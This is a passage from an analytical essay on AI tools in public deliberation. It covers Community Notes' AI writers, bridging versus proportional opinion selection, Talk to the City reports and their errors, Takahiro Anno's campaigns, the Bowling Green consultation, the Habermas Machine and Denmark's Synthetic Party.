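DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, objects to X's control over the writing, since X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. Miller and colleagues say that their writer uses the same interface, quotas and scoring as any other, and the company has published its code. This is a good answer to the charge that X favours its own notes in the scoring, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. NewsGuard found that Elon Musk, X's owner, had promoted at least four false claims about the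 midterms, none of which carried a note. His company now writes about half of the corrections the public sees.

Weyl and Tang's division of labour still holds at the last step, because only human ratings can get a note published. Before then, the AI now does much more than suggest wording. It decides which posts are worth writing notes for, discards drafts that no person has seen, and withdraws notes that it predicts people would not approve. A Polis convener has similar power over which statements participants see. Contributors can still write about any post, so the AI cannot stop them from raising a subject, but that safeguard weakens if people stop writing.

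Training a model on past approval also encourages notes that raters will like, which are not always true. In the Los Angeles case, a separate X tool, which drafts notes for experienced contributors to edit, confirmed that the screenshot was genuine but at first missed that the claim was false. Raters approved neither that version nor the accurate notes.

### Minorities and conflict

Critics also object that rewarding agreement buries minority views. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, tested this on data from Remesh, a platform where participants write opinions and vote on each other's. Groups of roughly 100 to 300 Americans had answered questions about protest, and each algorithm picked a few opinions to represent each group. The bridging rule ranked each opinion by its approval in the political group that liked it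 least.

Hafid and colleagues compared this with rules designed to achieve justified representation, a standard from the theory of voting. Suppose *n* people take part and there is room for *k* opinions. If at least *n*/*k* people all approve the same opinion, at least one of them must approve something in the final selection. This is a modest guarantee. With 300 people and five places, a group of 60 who agree on an opinion may have only one member who approves anything selected. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, also divides the participants evenly among the selected opinions, so that two very popular ones cannot represent nearly everyone. Hafid and colleagues developed a third version that also avoids near-duplicates.

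On the controversial questions, when only two or three opinions were selected, their version typically left the fewest people without one they approved of. Bridging did better than taking the most popular opinions, which was no better than a random choice, but it usually did worse than the proportional rules. The differences were less consistent with longer selections. Bridging did find the opinions with the broadest support across political groups, as its design ensures.

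Only two of the six questions were controversial, and software had filled in the votes that participants did not cast. The results also held for data from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK, where every vote was real. However, Hafid and colleagues used only recorded votes, so their study does not show how participants would react to the different selections. Their bridging rule also relied on people's declared politics, which Community Notes doesn't use.

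The objection is therefore strongest against using bridging alone to summarise a debate, because a large minority has a claim to some of the space in a summary. It is weaker against Community Notes, because a fifth of the raters should not be able to attach a disputed correction to a post merely because they deserve representation.

Weyl and Tang reply that bridging can also reveal new divisions and help people organise around them. This fits Polis better than X, because Polis displays its opinion groups, while ordinary users of X see only the notes that succeed. X publishes the underlying data, and NoteTracker, a dashboard from Toronto Metropolitan University, distinguishes deadlocked notes from those with too few ratings. Researchers can therefore see where people disagree, though the 2022 model could place that disagreement only on a single scale. Wojcik and colleagues found that a second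 scale did little to improve the model's predictions, but they had only a small early dataset.

### From notes to whole feeds

Wojcik and colleagues mention a leaderboard of Twitter users whose posts both Democrats and Republicans liked, a modest forerunner of Weyl and Tang's idea of a bridging feed.

Applying the rule to a whole feed would change what happens when people disagree. If raters deadlock over a note, the false post keeps circulating without a correction. In a bridging feed, the post itself would need approval from both sides to rank highly, so the rumour about the 24,000 votes would probably have ranked low even if people didn't agree on why it was false. An accurate report that one side disliked would also rank low, as would a small minority's appeal for attention. Separate rankings for each community, as Weyl and Tang propose, would reduce this problem, though not for a minority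 that the software failed to identify.

The success of published notes is weak evidence that such a feed would work. Contributors judge whether a note is helpful, whereas a like on an ordinary post may express loyalty or amusement. Twitter's experiment also measured the effect of adding a correction below a post, not of changing the order in which posts appear. The size of the possible benefit is also uncertain because, as Plurality acknowledges, research is mixed on whether existing feeds increase polarisation.

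## Talk to the City: language models that summarise and speak for groups

Talk to the City, an open-source program from the AI Objectives Institute, analyses what people say, whereas Polis and the Community Notes algorithm use only how others vote on it. A convener gives it survey answers, meeting transcripts or recorded interviews, and a language model turns them into a report on what the group thinks. According to the AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), a report on about 100 paragraph-long answers usually costs less than ten dollars. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls such tools a "partial but meaningful solution" to the trade-off between the size of a deliberation and its depth. How far they solve it depends on how much of what people meant is kept in the summary.

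### From comments to a report

Turan and McKenzie (2024), in *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?*, describe the program's four steps. An invented comment shows what can happen at each. Suppose a county asks residents how to improve transport, and a hospital cleaner writes:

"My last bus goes at seven, so after a late shift I walk home along a road with no pavement. I don't need more buses in the day. One at eleven would do, but don't cut the school bus to pay for it."

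The model first reads all the responses and drafts a list of topics and subtopics. It might put "bus services" and "walking" under "transport". If few people mention shift work, it gets no heading, and the cleaner's single problem of getting home at night falls under both "bus services" and "walking".

Next, the model extracts the main claims from each response and files them under the subtopics. From this comment it might take "buses should run later" and "roads need pavements". Both are accurate, but the cleaner supports a later bus only if the school bus is kept, and a model extracting short claims can easily drop a condition like that.

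The model then merges equivalent claims within each subtopic. If it treats "buses should run later" as equivalent to 40 requests for more frequent buses, the report will list the cleaner as wanting something she said she didn't need. Finally, the program sorts the topics by number of claims and produces a web page with charts. Common complaints come first, and a concern that only one person raised is easy to miss.

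Each claim in the report links to the quotations behind it, so a reader can still find out what the cleaner meant by opening her quotation. This works only if the reader opens it and it includes her last sentence. The convener can change how long the quotations are.

Something similar happened in Taiwan, where the program summarised five workshops on AI with more than 400 participants. One version of the report said technology might reduce how often caregivers visit the hospital. One comment behind this claim was about people who accompany patients, but another was about patients' own visits. Turan and McKenzie found that shortening the list of topics made the topics less clear, so they kept a long report that was harder to skim.

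### How accurate the reports are

The most careful check came from a project with Silent Cry, a non-profit that serves formerly incarcerated people. The program processed about eight hours of video interviews with 12 people in Michigan, and each participant then reviewed every claim the model had drawn from their interview. They flagged 26 of the 529 claims, or 4.91 per cent. Seven were inaccurate, four were under the wrong topic, and the other 15 were duplicates or claims that participants wanted removed for other reasons. Turan and McKenzie report that the model did not make up any claims.

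This result is encouraging because the judges were the speakers. But 12 long interviews are an easier test than thousands of hurried comments, and the AI Objectives Institute says that up to 10 per cent of the claims in its reports have been redundant or misfiled. The participants also reviewed only what the model had included. One woman who could not find housing after leaving prison moved into an abandoned house and repaired it over several years, and the owner eventually signed it over to her. No version of the report used her story among the quotations about access to housing. The error rate does not measure such omissions, so every claim in a report can be correct even when the most telling evidence is missing.

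### Talking to a group

In another version of Talk to the City, the reader chats with an agent that represents a group. Audrey Tang demonstrated it to OpenAI staff in a discussion that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published as *Conversation with OpenAI*. The program takes a cluster of similar opinions, from Polis or from Twitter posts, and gives it to a language model as background. The model then answers questions as someone in the cluster most likely would. Tang called the cluster "a virtual persona of sorts". People could question it and then go back to Polis to write better statements.

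This is a good way to explore an unfamiliar point of view, but it lacks the report's main safeguard. If a reader asks the agent about something the group never discussed, there is no quotation to check the answer against. The agent also answers as if it were one person, which can hide disagreement within the group. Tang remarked that Twitter users might not reply to direct messages, "but you can pretend that they would". Pretending is fine for preparing a discussion, but nobody should report the agent's answers as the group's opinion.

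### Anno's campaign and its successors

Takahiro Anno, a software engineer and science-fiction writer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 without the backing of an established party. He published his manifesto on GitHub and used Talk to the City to map voters' views. Plurality reports that in 15 days people raised 232 issues and proposed 104 changes to the manifesto, of which Anno adopted 85. An AI avatar on YouTube answered about 7,400 questions, 77 per cent of those it received. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, give totals of 8,600 questions and 87 accepted changes. Anno won more than 150,000 votes, or 2.3 per cent, and came fifth out of 56 candidates.

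Nobody knows how many votes Anno would have won without the tools, so his result doesn't show that these methods can work in elections, although Plurality treats it as a sign that they can. An AI avatar attracts publicity however well it answers, and some voters may just have wanted a young engineer in office. Even if every question had come from a different supporter, those supporters would have cast only about 5 per cent of his votes. The changes to the manifesto are better evidence that he listened. One suggestion, public funding to vaccinate pregnant women against the respiratory virus RSV, entered his platform within a day, although some of the other changes were technical.

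Talk to the City remained in use in Japan after the election. In October 2024 an election programme used it to confront politicians with citizens' concerns, and by mid-December Anno had collected more than 10,000 opinions for a project on Tokyo's long-term plan. In May 2025 he announced that he would run for the upper house of parliament as president of a new party, Team Mirai, with at least ten candidates. The Japan Times (2025) reported that he called the challenge "baseless, fameless and fundless". He won a seat that July, and the party received more than 1.5 million votes. *Debugging democracy* (2026) reports that the party also made a breakthrough in the lower house in 2026.

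By then the party had built its own tools, including a chatbot called Idobata that turns a conversation into a proposed change to the manifesto. The first full version of the manifesto drew about 9,700 suggestions, 98 per cent of them through the chatbot. The party accepted 348, including 190 from the chatbot. It accepted about 2 per cent of the chatbot's suggestions, compared with roughly four-fifths of the few that people filed directly. The chatbot brought in ideas that the party wanted, but it also gave the people who decide far more to read and reject.

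Another tool interviews people and asks follow-up questions. By December 2025 it had held more than 8,200 interviews on about 15 topics. For a bill to shrink parliament, a model condensed more than 36,000 messages into 13 findings with dozens of citations. The party published the anonymous interviews so readers could check the findings. Anno told Schneier and Sanders that the participants select themselves and that the AI may distort what they say, so he uses the results to discover views he hadn't considered rather than to count support.

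### Bowling Green

The largest American trial took place in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky. Warren County, which includes the city, expects its population to grow from about 150,000 to 233,000 by 2050. In early 2025 it asked residents what they wanted the area to become. *We Asked. You answered*, published by What Could BG Be?, reports that 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes on Polis in 33 days. They contributed about 4,000 ideas. Sensemaker, a tool that Google's Jigsaw unit built on the Gemini language model, then sorted the ideas into topics and summarised them. The published report marks these summaries with an asterisk.

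The average participant voted about 131 times, which is a lot for Polis but covers only about 3 per cent of the ideas. No one could have followed the whole conversation without a summary. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* says the tool saved 28 days of work and that 83 per cent of residents surveyed expected the report to improve the plan. Both figures come from the vendor, and neither measures whether the summaries were accurate.

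Woodruff and Carlson report in *How a Kentucky community is using AI* that more than half of the proposals had 80 per cent agreement. County leader Doug Gorman told Bowling Green Daily News, in *What Could BG Be?*, that redeveloping the riverfront was among them. But people could support such ideas without choosing between them or paying for them, and Woodruff and Carlson note that some of the priorities conflict. An analysis for the area's next comprehensive plan, published by BG2050 (2026), found that support for bicycle lanes and trails became more mixed when they required large tax increases or took space from cars. Residents also tended to dislike branding Bowling Green as an "AI capital".

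Participation was impressive for a local consultation. A homeowner told Woodruff and Carlson that she could take part before work or during a break, and the founder of a refugee organisation said that the survey made his community feel included. The 7,890 participants were about 5 per cent of the county's population. The usual figure of a tenth is too generous because it counts only Bowling Green's residents, while the consultation covered the whole county. The organisers stored no demographic data, so nobody can check which residents were missing. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* describes a national successor that responded to this problem by choosing its participants, a sample of around 2,500 Americans from every congressional district, balanced by factors including age, race, party and education.

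Volunteers in eight groups, on subjects such as housing and public health, combined the voting results with their own ideas, and on 30 April 2026 the project presented nine priorities to Warren County's governing body. The county's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) recommends riverfront development, but also a larger convention centre and a coordinated story about the region. Because the volunteers mixed public and private suggestions, it is hard to tell how much the consultation changed. The analysis for the comprehensive plan separates ideas that most opinion groups support from those that divide them, and it describes itself as a starting point for committees, not a replacement for deliberation.

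### Models that mediate

A mediator tries to find something people can accept together, whereas a summary only reports their existing views. The best-known experiment with an AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

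Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select one. The participants write criticisms of the selected statement, and the system uses these to produce revised statements for them to judge.

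The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together during the process. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

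The machine's advantage over the human mediators is modest, and those mediators were other participants, not professionals. Participants wrote to the machine instead of talking to one another, and it could not check facts or keep a discussion on topic. The experiment therefore shows that a model can draft a statement that a small group will accept, but not that it can replace a facilitator in a heated meeting.

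People may also accept a statement because it is vague. In Tang's conversation with OpenAI, Arka Dhar pointed out that people readily agree with general statements but disagree over the details. Tang replied that bland statements are useful early on because they show that agreement is possible, but participants then have to press for specifics. An AI mediator that optimises only for approval may stop at bland statements.

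### Who can challenge the summary

Critics worry most that summaries will underrepresent minority views. A view that few people hold produces few claims, and Talk to the City puts the topics with the most claims first. Turan and McKenzie add that developers often train models to avoid offensive language, which may lead the models to soften unpopular opinions that people expressed. Tessler and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary when they analysed the Habermas Machine's statements: successful ones included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. But its groups were small and every member could object to a draft. When there are thousands of comments, people may never learn that a summary left theirs out.

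Even a person who notices a mistake may be unable to fix it. Talk to the City's *tttc-turbo documentation* describes a button for marking a claim as inaccurate, miscategorised or not part of the dataset. In the documented version, only the last option works, and it hides the claim. The cleaner could hide a distorted version of her view but not correct it, and she could not use the button to add a comment that the model left out.

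The convener who runs the program also has a good deal of power, because they can edit the model's instructions, suggest the main themes, set the number of topics and decide how readily the model merges claims. Turan and McKenzie argue that a model is more impartial than an analyst drawn from the group because it gains nothing from the outcome. That is true of the model, but the person writing its instructions may have a stake in the result. Publishing the instructions and the original comments would be a better protection, since opponents could then rerun the analysis with different settings. Bowling Green's organisers released their full dataset, which makes at least some of this possible.

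Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that what people prefer depends partly on the setting in which they are asked, so a group seldom has a finished collective will for a model to discover. They think a model can still offer a reasonable interpretation of what people think and help them look for agreement, but they warn against using its output to make binding decisions or to justify a decision that politicians have already taken.

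Participants in the Habermas Machine judge the group statement themselves, so a statement they endorse can fairly be described as one they accept. Their endorsement doesn't show that it represents people outside the group, or that it is the only statement the group would have accepted. There is less evidence that a Talk to the City report represents its participants' views, since they usually don't vote on it.

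Human checking can make either kind of text more reliable. In the UK, DSIT's *Consult*, a government tool for analysing consultation responses, suggests themes, but civil servants write the report. Turan and McKenzie recommend asking participants to confirm summaries of their views and comparing the model's summary with a human one. Traceable quotations help readers find overstated claims. To find omissions, someone has to take a random sample of the original comments and check whether the report reflects each one. This would have caught the missing story about the abandoned house if the sample had included it.

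### Models that deliberate for groups

Weyl and Tang's boldest idea is that language models could represent groups in a debate, and perhaps deliberate with one another. Their example is Denmark's Synthetic Party, which the artists' group Computer Lars and the technology organisation MindFuture founded in 2022. The founders noticed that 15 to 20 per cent of Danes regularly don't vote and that more than 200 tiny parties had failed to win seats. They trained a language model on material from these parties, and it produced a broad and often contradictory programme. In theory, the party would speak for these non-voters and win 20 to 36 of the 179 seats in parliament.

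This makes a good point as art about whom elections leave out, but it fails as representation from the start because the model learned from people who founded parties, and they are hardly typical of people who don't vote. Some abstainers distrust politics, some are content, and others are ill or busy. None of them chose the model or approved its programme. The projected seats are based on the number of abstainers, without any evidence that they would vote for it.

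A model trained on a group's own words would avoid the first of these problems. A convener could test it by hiding some members' answers and checking how well the model predicts them. The Habermas Machine already relies on a limited form of such prediction to estimate how people will rank statements. But it works from opinions those people have just written on the same question, and then shows them the result. A model negotiating for a town, by contrast, would soon have to respond to proposals its residents had never considered.

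A model that spoke for a group would also have to make concessions. The concessions Uber and its taxi rivals offered in Taiwan mattered because the people who made them could carry them out and be held responsible if they didn't. Two models could reach the same bargain in seconds, but they couldn't commit drivers to it. Their agreement would be a draft for the drivers and the company to discuss, which fits Weyl and Tang's more cautious description of such a model as an aid to a human representative.
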